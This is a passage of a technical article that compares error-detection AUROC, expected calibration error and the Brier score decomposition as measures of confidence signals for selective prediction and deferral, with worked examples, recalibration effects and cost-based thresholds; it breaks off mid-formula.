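# Error-Detection AUROC and Calibration Error as Metrics for Selective Prediction and Deferral

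## Confidence signals, deferral and the two metrics

In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and withholds an answer on the rest. In deferral, the system passes a withheld input to another decision-maker, such as a person or a second model. Both need a confidence signal, which is a number given with each prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces selective prediction to work by Chow in 1957, under the name "reject option".

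Researchers commonly judge confidence signals with two metrics. Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how reliably correct predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated confidence is from the observed accuracy. A signal can do well on one metric and badly on the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one. These reports separate right from wrong answers perfectly, but the 99% is badly calibrated because every answer given that confidence is wrong.

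### One input, from prediction to outcome

One example is the chain of models that Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. Their "decision models" check text from other models for hallucinations, such as claims that a source document does not support. A decision model writes no text and instead picks one of a few fixed verdicts, returning a probability for each verdict. In one test item, a news article reports that three attackers died and a summary of it gives the number as four, so the right verdict is "hallucinated".

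To illustrate their procedure with an invented number, suppose a model gives that verdict a probability of 0.38. Since 0.38 is below one half, the model's prediction is "not hallucinated", which is wrong. Its confidence is the probability of the verdict it picked, 0.62, which the system compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, the system keeps the verdict and fails to flag the false summary. If the threshold is 0.70, the system defers to a second model. If the second model's confidence is also too low, a third one decides.

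A higher threshold would also send a correct verdict with a confidence of 0.62 to the second model, which would at best repeat it using extra compute and at worst overturn it. The first model therefore has four possible outcomes: it answers correctly, answers wrongly, defers a mistake, or defers a correct answer unnecessarily. A better confidence signal lets the system defer more mistakes while deferring fewer correct answers.

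Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this down formally. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the confidence signal for input $x$ and $\theta$ the threshold. The selection function $g(x)$ equals 1, meaning "answer", when $\kappa(x) \ge \theta$, and 0 otherwise. With $\ell$ equal to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one,

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{\text{coverage}}.$$

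Coverage is the fraction of inputs the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. An operating point is a chosen threshold together with the coverage and selective risk it produces. Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image classifier with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and set a target selective risk of at most 2%. The resulting system answered 84.7% of the held-out test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. Moving the threshold through its whole range traces the risk–coverage curve, which some researchers summarise by the area under it (AURC).

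Selective risk does not measure what happens to deferred inputs. A system can have very low selective risk and still perform poorly overall if the person or model that handles the deferred inputs is no better than the system on the hard cases.

### Where the confidence number comes from

For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, the usual confidence signal is the maximum class probability. The last layer of the network (the softmax) produces one positive number per class, the numbers sum to one, and the largest is the confidence. With two classes this is $\max(p, 1-p)$, as in the example above, so it is never below 0.5.

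A language model has no such fixed list. It generates an answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score lower merely because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) therefore describes a length-normalised version, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of the same quantity. The two versions rank answers identically, but only the first lies between 0 and 1 and can be used directly in a calibration metric.

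Another token-probability signal comes from asking the model a second question. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the model answers and is then asked whether its answer is correct, with "True" and "False" as the permitted replies. The confidence is the probability of "True" as the next token, so the model does not need to generate a reply.

Verbalized confidence is simpler to collect because it only requires prompting the model to state how sure it is, as a number or a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Verbalized confidence is popular largely because it works on models that don't reveal token probabilities. However, a program has to find the number in the model's text, and it can fail without anyone noticing.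 *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected verbalized confidence from 33 language models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. Its first version reported an oddly low error-detection AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B, because 980 of that model's 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that the parsing program had filled in whenever it found no number. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC was 0.800.

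Agreement among samples is another confidence signal. The system asks the model the same question $K$ times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) call this self-consistency in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. It needs only the model's answers, but each extra sample requires another full run, which takes a lot of compute for models that write long chains of reasoning. The signal is also coarse with few samples, since two samples allow only the values 0.5 and 1.

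The last kind of signal is a trained correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from the language model's internal activations whether the answer is right. Training one requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a typical recipe, which fits a separate logistic regression for each layer and token position on activations from 3,000 trivia questions, with five-fold cross-validation. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the best such probes beat verbalized confidence in all three domains tested.

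*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can score well on a mixed set of questions just by recognising the hard ones. Early in the model's reasoning, the activations added little across questions once the comparison accounted for difficulty, though they still helped to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. This matters less for deferral than for theories of machine introspection, because a system that reliably hands over hard questions is useful whatever the mechanism. But the probe is hard to justify if an estimate of difficulty that needs less compute works as well.

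These signals are not interchangeable, even within one model. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal direction that predicts accuracy was nearly orthogonal to the direction behind verbalized confidence. A claim that a model "is well calibrated" therefore means little unless we know which confidence signal it refers to.

### Error-detection AUROC: counting pairs

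Take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong prediction. Give the pair 1 point if the correct prediction has the higher confidence, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise. Error-detection AUROC is the average score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{c}}\, n_{\text{w}}} \sum_{i \in \text{correct}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

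Here $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $n_{\text{c}}$ and $n_{\text{w}}$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions. A value of 0.5 means the signal carries no usable ordering, and 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. Consider ten answers from an imaginary model:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
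|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Six answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, the wrong answer does in 4, and 7 are ties. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) / 24, or 0.69. If ties counted as zero, the same ten answers would score 0.54. Verbalized confidence produces many ties because models mostly report a few round numbers.

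Error-detection AUROC across the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas ranged from 0.498, for the small Gemma 3 1B, to 0.806, for Claude Opus 4.6. The metric is undefined if a model makes no mistakes, because there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got all the forced-choice trials right and so had no error-detection AUROC, although its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence.

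Error-detection AUROC is easy to confuse with the ordinary AUROC of a binary classifier. The ordinary AUROC measures how well the score $p$ ranks cases by class, for instance hallucinated cases above sound ones. Error-detection AUROC measures how well confidence ranks the classifier's correct decisions above its incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues compute both and call the error-detection version conf-AUROC. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own judgements make the same distinction between type 1 and type 2, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes the type 2 curve as a comparison of confidence between correct and incorrect decisions. In the literature on language models, "type-2 AUROC" and "AUROC2" also mean error-detection AUROC.

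The two can come apart completely. Imagine five summaries, one hallucinated and four sound. A model gives the hallucinated one a probability of 0.90 of being hallucinated, and the sound ones 0.80, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40. The ordinary AUROC is a perfect 1, because the hallucinated summary has the highest score. With the cut at 0.5, the model makes one mistake, on the sound summary at 0.80. Its confidence in that mistake is 0.80, while its confidence in the four correct verdicts is 0.90, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60. Only one of the four beats the mistake, so the error-detection AUROC is 0.25, worse than chance. Someone who used this confidence to choose which verdicts to double-check would check three correct ones first. (Moving the cut to 0.85 would remove the mistake. Ordinary AUROC does not depend on where the cut lies; error-detection AUROC does, since the cut determines which decisions are wrong.)

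### ECE and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with a simple case: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every confidence level,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

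With finite data nobody can check this at every possible $p$, so ECE sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ it compares the average confidence with the share of correct predictions, and then averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

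The ten answers in the table fall into three bins. The bins' gaps of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.22, weighted by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, give an ECE of 0.17, where 0 is the best possible value.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The diagonal represents perfect calibration. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than the stated confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. All three bins in the table would lie below it. In a real diagram from Liu and colleagues, the decision model gpt-6-luna checked whether responses agreed with their source documents. Its accuracy stayed under 0.50 at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95, so even a verdict at 0.95 should be trusted no more than a coin toss.

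Guo and colleagues warn that these diagrams do not show how many predictions each bin holds. A bin with a large gap may hold only a few predictions, so most of the calibration error may come from a smaller gap in a fuller bin. On average over the five kinds of hallucination in the same experiments, gpt-6-luna gave 65% of its verdicts a confidence of 0.9 or more and was right on 77% of those, so its confidence in them exceeded its accuracy by at least 13 points. A histogram of confidence next to the diagram shows how many predictions fall in each bin.

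### Where the two measures came from

Neither metric began with language models. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made AUROC a standard test for error detection in deep learning. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability of ordinary classifiers as the signal and measured how well it separated correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100. However, the softmax values were poor estimates of the probability that a prediction was correct. The digit classifier's average confidence on its mistakes was 86%, and its confidence on random noise was 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is misleading in isolation but works well for comparing one prediction with another.

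A year later, Guo and colleagues studied calibration. They credit ECE to Naeini and colleagues (2015) and reliability diagrams to statistical work from 1983. They found that a 110-layer network from 2016 was more accurate than a 5-layer network of the 1998 type but far more overconfident, and that ECE rose as networks grew deeper and wider. They also showed that fitting a single recalibration parameter on labelled data removed much of this overconfidence.

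Both sets of results are too old to be quoted as facts about current systems. Even for image classifiers, the findings changed within a few years. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer architectures were both accurate and well calibrated. The two metrics, however, remain in use.

### Is a ranking enough?

Researchers still disagree about which metric to use. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their study of three reasoning models on 17 tasks because ECE assumes that confidence scores can be read as probabilities. Verbalized confidence is often poorly scaled, and agreement among samples changes in steps whose size depends on the number of samples. They argued that penalising these signals for their scale would hide whether they carry information about correctness. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the same view in 2017, arguing that the ideal signal for a threshold rule only has to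 rank predictions correctly. This is a strong argument, but coarse signals affect AUROC too. A signal with two possible values produces ties, and AUROC counts each tie between a correct and an incorrect answer as half.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense disagree, calling ranking "less interpretable and less useful for deployment" than calibration. They note that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

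Their complaint about missing data is fair, but their argument for preferring calibration is weaker because its motivating example is about ranking. The example compares two models that are both right 90% of the time and favors the one whose errors can be told apart from its correct answers. But either model could report 90% confidence on every answer and be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would not distinguish errors from correct answers. They concede this with their own example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

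The better argument for calibration is that people read the confidence values. Servajean and Servajean distinguish systems that act alone, which need only assess their own uncertainty, from systems that advise or decide jointly with a person, which must also communicate it. If every confidence value is ten points too high, a threshold inside a program still works just as well, provided that someone set it using those inflated values. But the same error can mislead a radiologist who sees "95%" beside a scan and takes it literally.

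## What the mathematics says each metric can register

Consider 100 predictions, 90 of them correct, and two confidence signals for them. Signal A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90. Signal B gives 0.80 to every correct prediction and 0.60 to every wrong one.

A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90, which equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Pairing each of the 90 correct predictions with each of the 10 wrong ones gives 900 pairs. A ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. B gives the correct prediction higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. But B's confidence is 0.80 on the correct predictions, where accuracy is 1, and 0.60 on the wrong ones, where accuracy is 0. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.60, so B's ECE is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24.

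With B and a threshold of 0.70, a system answers 90 inputs correctly and defers the 10 that it would have got wrong, which is the best any signal could do. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a model with 90% accuracy can reach zero selective risk up to a coverage of 0.90, and that beyond this its selective accuracy is at most 0.90 divided by the coverage. With A, the system either answers everything, at a selective risk of 10%, or defers everything. If it deferred 10 inputs at random, it would catch one mistake on average.

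B's numbers would still mislead anyone who took them literally.

### Strictly increasing transformations

Recalibration replaces each confidence $c$ with $f(c)$, where $f$ is a function fitted on labelled data. The formula for AUROC uses the confidence values only to check whether $c_i > c_j$ or $c_i = c_j$. If $f$ is strictly increasing, it preserves both order and ties, so every pair keeps its score and the AUROC cannot change.

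*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a paper on threat scores in cybersecurity, states this as a corollary and adds that accuracy also stays the same at equivalent thresholds. When a deferral system's threshold moves from $t$ to $f(t)$, the system answers exactly the same inputs as before.

ECE, on the other hand, can change a great deal. Let $f$ map B's 0.60 to $a$ and its 0.80 to $b$, with $a < b$. As long as the two values fall in different bins,

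$$\text{ECE} = 0.9\,(1-b) + 0.1\,a.$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the ECE is 0. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.15$, it is 0.77. Other choices give an ECE anywhere from 0 to almost 0.9, and the AUROC is 1 in every case.

Recalibration repairs B completely, but no function can do the same for A. Any $f$, increasing or not, turns A's 100 copies of 0.90 into 100 copies of a single number, so the AUROC stays at 0.5 and the ECE can only get worse. Improving A requires a signal that carries different information.

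This is a good reason to give AUROC more weight than ECE when choosing between signals, if labelled data for recalibration will be available. A's ties are permanent, and without such data B's miscalibration is too.

### Where recalibration does change the ranking

Two common recalibration methods are not strictly increasing functions of the confidence. One is isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing function that comes closest to the labelled outcomes. "Non-decreasing" allows flat stretches. If a higher confidence level turns out less accurate than the level below it, isotonic regression gives both the same value. Here is an invented signal with three levels, on two sets of 100 predictions:

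| Confidence | Predictions | Correct in the fitting data | Correct in new data | Value after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 46 | 49 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 29 | 26 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 |

In the fitting data, the predictions at 0.90 were slightly less accurate than those at 0.80, so the method merged the two levels. Merging them raises the AUROC on those data from 0.63 to 0.67, because ties replace pairs that were mostly in the wrong order. Isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on its fitting data, since it merges levels only where their order was wrong or made no difference. But the reversal here was due to chance. In the new data the original order was right, so merging lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67. It also removes an operating point, because no threshold can separate the top 50 predictions from the next 30.

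Isotonic regression and histogram binning preserve the order of the scores only where the fitted function has no flat stretches. In histogram binning the function is flat across every bin, because the method replaces each confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot write that both methods preserve the order and therefore leave the set of accepted inputs unchanged, but later in the same section they advise against histogram binning because it destroys the order within each bin. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that a version of histogram binning was the best calibration method overall but lowered the AUROC in most cases, because it left only about ten different confidence values.

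Temperature scaling, the one-parameter method that Guo and colleagues tested, can change the ranking in a different way. It divides all the logits (the raw class scores that go into the softmax) by the same number $T$. If $\Delta_j$ is the gap between the highest logit and that of class $j$, the confidence becomes

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j / T}}.$$

With two classes the sum has one term, so a larger gap means a higher confidence at every temperature, and the order never changes. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T = 3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks first. In the first input, both lower classes are moderately close to the top class, and the higher temperature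 raises their probabilities a lot relative to it. In the second input, one class was already almost level with the top class, so its relative probability can rise only slightly, and the other is far behind.

Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC on questions with four options, so the claim in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that it leaves AUROC invariant is not quite right. Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling very rarely swaps the order of two inputs, because their confidences coincide only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak, because two inputs swap whenever the temperature at which their confidences coincide lies between 1 and the fitted $T$, which need not be rare.

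Their experiment on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. Temperature scaling improved the ECE of three image classifiers of different sizes but left their distance from the best possible accuracy–coverage curve largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five independently trained networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging reorders the predictions using information that a single network's confidence lacks.

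### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score registers both kinds of fault. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy (1973) with splitting the score into three terms.

To derive them, group the predictions by confidence. Level $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ predictions, with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the overall accuracy is $a$. Within one level, the average squared difference is $(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1 - a_k)$. The first part comes from stating the wrong number. The second is the variance of the outcomes around the level's own accuracy, and it would remain even if the number were right. By the law of total variance, the average of that second part over all levels is the overall variance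 $a(1-a)$ minus the variance between levels. Hence

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A high reliability value is bad, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy, and it is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The third row of the table below is B with its two values swapped, so wrong predictions get 0.80 and correct ones 0.60.

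| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.072 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| B with values swapped | 0.208 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.208 |

The uncertainty term depends only on the model's accuracy, so it is the same for every signal on the same predictions. It equals the Brier score of a signal that, like A, always gives the overall accuracy. A signal has a lower Brier score than A only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. B narrowly meets this condition. Perfect recalibration would bring B's Brier score to 0 by removing its reliability term, but it would not lower A's score.

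ECE and the reliability term of the Brier score both average the same gaps between confidence and accuracy, but ECE uses their absolute values and the reliability term uses their squares. Neither includes resolution. The Brier score doesn't replace examining its terms separately, because a model with good resolution can still score poorly if its reliability term is large.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on a two-class task, using the ordinary AUROC for ranking the classes. The naive Bayes model has the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67) but the worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). Its probabilities are bad, since always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The uncertainty term of the Brier score cannot exceed 0.25, so the model's reliability term must be at least 0.08 larger than its resolution term. Recalibration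 can repair this kind of fault.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split from squared error to other proper scores, such as the logarithmic score. A forecaster optimises a proper score on average by stating the true probability.

### Separation is related to resolution, but not the same

AUROC looks like the natural partner of resolution, since both are indifferent to a strictly increasing recalibration. They differ in three ways.

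Resolution does not depend on whether higher confidence goes with higher or lower accuracy. Swapping B's confidence values leaves its resolution at 0.09 but lowers its AUROC to 0, because every wrong prediction now has higher confidence than every correct one. A system that deferred its low-confidence predictions would then defer only correct answers.

Resolution also depends on the model's accuracy, because it can never exceed the uncertainty term. If 99 of the 100 predictions were correct and the signal still separated them perfectly from the wrong one, resolution would be only 0.0099, but AUROC would still be 1. This makes resolution hard to compare between models of different accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) counts AUROC among the measures that stay the same when the mix of the two classes changes, as long as the distribution of scores within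 each class stays the same. In error detection the two classes are correct and wrong predictions, so a change in accuracy is a change in this mix.

The last difference concerns how the two add up gaps in confidence, and it is clearest for a perfectly calibrated signal. Draw two predictions at random, independently, with confidences $C$ and $C'$. Because the signal is calibrated, the first is correct and the second wrong with probability $C(1 - C')$. Let $\mu$ be the overall accuracy, which for a calibrated signal equals the average confidence. The AUROC is then

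$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,C(1-C')\left(\mathbf{1}[C > C'] + \tfrac12 \mathbf{1}[C = C']\right)\right]}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

The two draws are interchangeable, so the numerator has the same value with $C$ and $C'$ swapped. Averaging the two versions turns it into $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C, C') - CC']$. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|C - C'|}{4\,\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

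For a calibrated signal on a model of given accuracy, the AUROC depends only on the average absolute difference between two randomly drawn confidence values. A's confidence values are all equal, so the formula gives 0.5. After recalibration, B's values are 0 and 1. Two random draws differ with probability 0.18, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.18/0.36 = 1.

The formula requires calibrated confidence. It would give 0.6 if applied to B's raw values of 0.60 and 0.80. Confidence values assigned at random have an expected AUROC of 0.5, however widely they are spread, so a wide histogram of raw confidence is not evidence of good separation.

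The resolution of a calibrated signal is the variance of its confidence, which equals $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}(C - C')^2$. AUROC adds up the differences and resolution adds up their squares, so resolution gives more weight to a few large gaps. Two more signals for the 100 predictions, both perfectly calibrated, come out in opposite orders:

| Signal | Confidence levels | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
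| C | 0 for 5 predictions, all wrong; 0.947 for 95, of which 90 are correct | 0.75 | 0.043 |
| D | 1 for 60 predictions, all correct; 0.75 for 40, of which 30 are correct | 0.83 | 0.015 |

If a reviewer has time for five cases, C is much better. All five cases the system sends are mistakes, whereas with D it has to pick five of the 40 doubtful cases at random and catches 1.25 mistakes on average. If the reviewer has time for 40 cases, D catches all ten mistakes and C catches about seven. Neither AUROC nor resolution alone is enough to choose between them, and ECE is 0 for both.

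Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, study the same mismatch for numerical outcomes, using the Gini score, which is a rescaled AUROC when outcomes are simply right or wrong. They show that in most practical cases the Gini score and Murphy's resolution term would rank predictors differently. They recommend the resolution term because the Gini score in effect weights errors differently for each predictor. But they study estimates of averages, as in actuarial work, where people use the number itself. For a signal used only to choose which cases to defer, C and D are a reason to check the risk–coverage curve before trusting either summary.

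### Grouping loss

A signal can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong probability for almost every individual case, because calibration depends only on the average outcome among cases given the same probability. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a hypothetical calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. Overall, 60% of the group have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one half and 20% in the other.

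They call the resulting loss "grouping loss". Let $S$ be the confidence, $C$ the actual accuracy among predictions with that confidence, and $Q$ the probability that this particular prediction is correct given everything about the input. For the Brier score,

$$\mathbb{E}(S - Y)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(S - C)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C - Q)^2}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(Q - Y)^2}_{\text{irreducible}},$$

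where $Y$ is the outcome. The calibration term is Murphy's reliability term, and the other two add up to uncertainty minus resolution. Grouping loss is therefore the resolution that a signal could still gain.

Signal A has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5 in both of the following cases, so these scores can't show whether a better signal exists. If each of the 100 predictions had a 90% chance of being correct, the grouping loss would be 0 and no signal could improve on A. If 50 of the inputs were easy, with a 100% chance of a correct prediction, and the other 50 were hard, with an 80% chance, the grouping loss would be 0.01, and a signal that separated easy inputs from hard ones would have an expected AUROC of about 0.78.

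Recalibration cannot reduce grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that an invertible recalibration leaves it unchanged, and that merging confidence levels with different accuracies increases it. Both results hold because recalibration gives the same new confidence to any two inputs that had the same original confidence.

Measuring grouping loss is harder than measuring calibration, because nobody observes $Q$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take predictions with roughly the same confidence and use a decision tree to divide them into regions based on the network's internal representation of the input. They then compare the regions' accuracy on data not used to fit the tree. If predictions at 0.7 split into two equally sized regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.01, and it could be higher because accuracy may also vary within each region.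 The method also subtracts the overestimates that come from chance differences between small regions and from putting nearby confidence values into one bin.

They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary validation images. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami, most networks had a substantial amount, and isotonic recalibration did not remove it. One recalibrated network, ConvNeXt Tiny, had a nearly perfect reliability diagram but was strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. A language model that sorted questions by topic had the same problem on topics absent from its training, but not on familiar ones. These models are now old, and the amounts may differ in current systems. The pattern is still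 a reason to distrust a good ECE on unfamiliar inputs, even after recalibration on those inputs.

Building on work by Gollakota and colleagues, Rabanser and Papernot suggest checking a deferral system for this problem by training a second model to predict whether the first one is right, using more than the confidence value. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the confidence does, the first model is giving the same confidence to inputs that the available information can separate by their chance of error, and the second model's output is a better signal for deferral. If it does no better, the result is less conclusive, because a stronger second model might still find a difference.

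## How the choice of threshold decides which metric matters

Whether miscalibration harms deferral decisions depends on how the deployer sets the threshold. A deployer can calculate it from how bad an error is compared with a deferral, which works only if the confidence values are usable as probabilities, or fit it on labelled data, which works for any signal that ranks predictions well. Much of the disagreement between supporters of AUROC and supporters of calibration arises because they assume different kinds of threshold.

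### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and deferring costs $d$ whether or not the prediction was right. For a prediction with probability $p$ of being wrong, answering costs $p$ on average and deferring costs $d$. So the system should answer when $p \le d$ and defer otherwise. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace this way of scoring to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. The average cost per input is

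$$\text{cost} = \text{selective risk} \times \text{coverage} + d\,(1 - \text{coverage}).$$

If the confidence equals the probability of being correct, the rule becomes "answer when the confidence is at least $1-d$", and setting the threshold requires no labelled data.

If errors differ in cost, the system should compare the deferral cost $d$ with the expected cost of answering. A 5% chance of an error that costs 10 gives an expected cost of 0.5, so the system should defer if $d$ is 0.3. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so if every error costs 1, a system with a deferral cost of 0.5 or more never needs to defer. For language models, Estienne and colleagues point out that the relevant probability is that of the answer's meaning, not its exact wording. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35 to two phrasings of the same answer, its confidence in that answer is 0.80.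 A system that used only the 0.45 could defer unnecessarily.

In the earlier example of 100 predictions with 10 errors, setting $d = 0.3$ puts the threshold at 0.70. With signal B (0.80 on correct predictions, 0.60 on wrong ones), the system defers exactly the 10 errors, for a total loss of 10 × 0.3 = 3. A new signal, E, gives 0.95 to correct predictions and 0.85 to wrong ones. Its AUROC is also 1, but both values are above 0.70, so the system answers everything, for a total loss of 10. Using labelled data to move E's threshold to 0.90 reduces the loss to 3.

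ECE does not predict this either. It is 0.24 for B and 0.13 for E, yet E's loss is more than three times B's. Chow's rule uses the confidence only to decide which side of $1-d$ a prediction falls on. B's confidence values are badly off, but they put predictions on the correct side of 0.70. E assigns 0.85 to ten wrong predictions, which puts them above the threshold.

If accuracy rises steadily with confidence, it is enough that a confidence of 0.70 goes with an accuracy of 0.70. The numbers elsewhere can be wrong by any amount that keeps them on the correct side. But the place where calibration matters moves with $d$:

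| Deferral cost $d$ | Threshold $1-d$ | Total cost with B | Total cost with E | Either signal, threshold refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

At $d = 0.1$ the ranking of the two signals reverses, because B's score of 0.80 on correct answers is now below the threshold and the system defers all 100 predictions.

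A model can also have a low ECE and still be miscalibrated at the threshold. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 0.999, but ten-bin ECE measures only the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all predictions with confidence from 0.9 to 1.

### When the cost is not yet known

People often have to choose a signal without knowing $d$. They can then average the loss over the costs that might apply. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that this average depends on how the deployer will set the threshold, and that different ways of setting it lead to different familiar metrics.

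Their theorems concern two-class classifiers. To use them for deferral, let the classes be "wrong" and "correct", and treat deferring a prediction as classifying it as wrong. Let $\pi_0$ be the error rate and $\pi_1$ the accuracy. Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of wrong predictions that a threshold $t$ defers, and $F_1(t)$ the share of correct ones. The loss is

$$Q(t; c) = 2\,\bigl\{\, c\,\pi_0\,(1 - F_0(t)) + (1-c)\,\pi_1 F_1(t) \,\bigr\},$$

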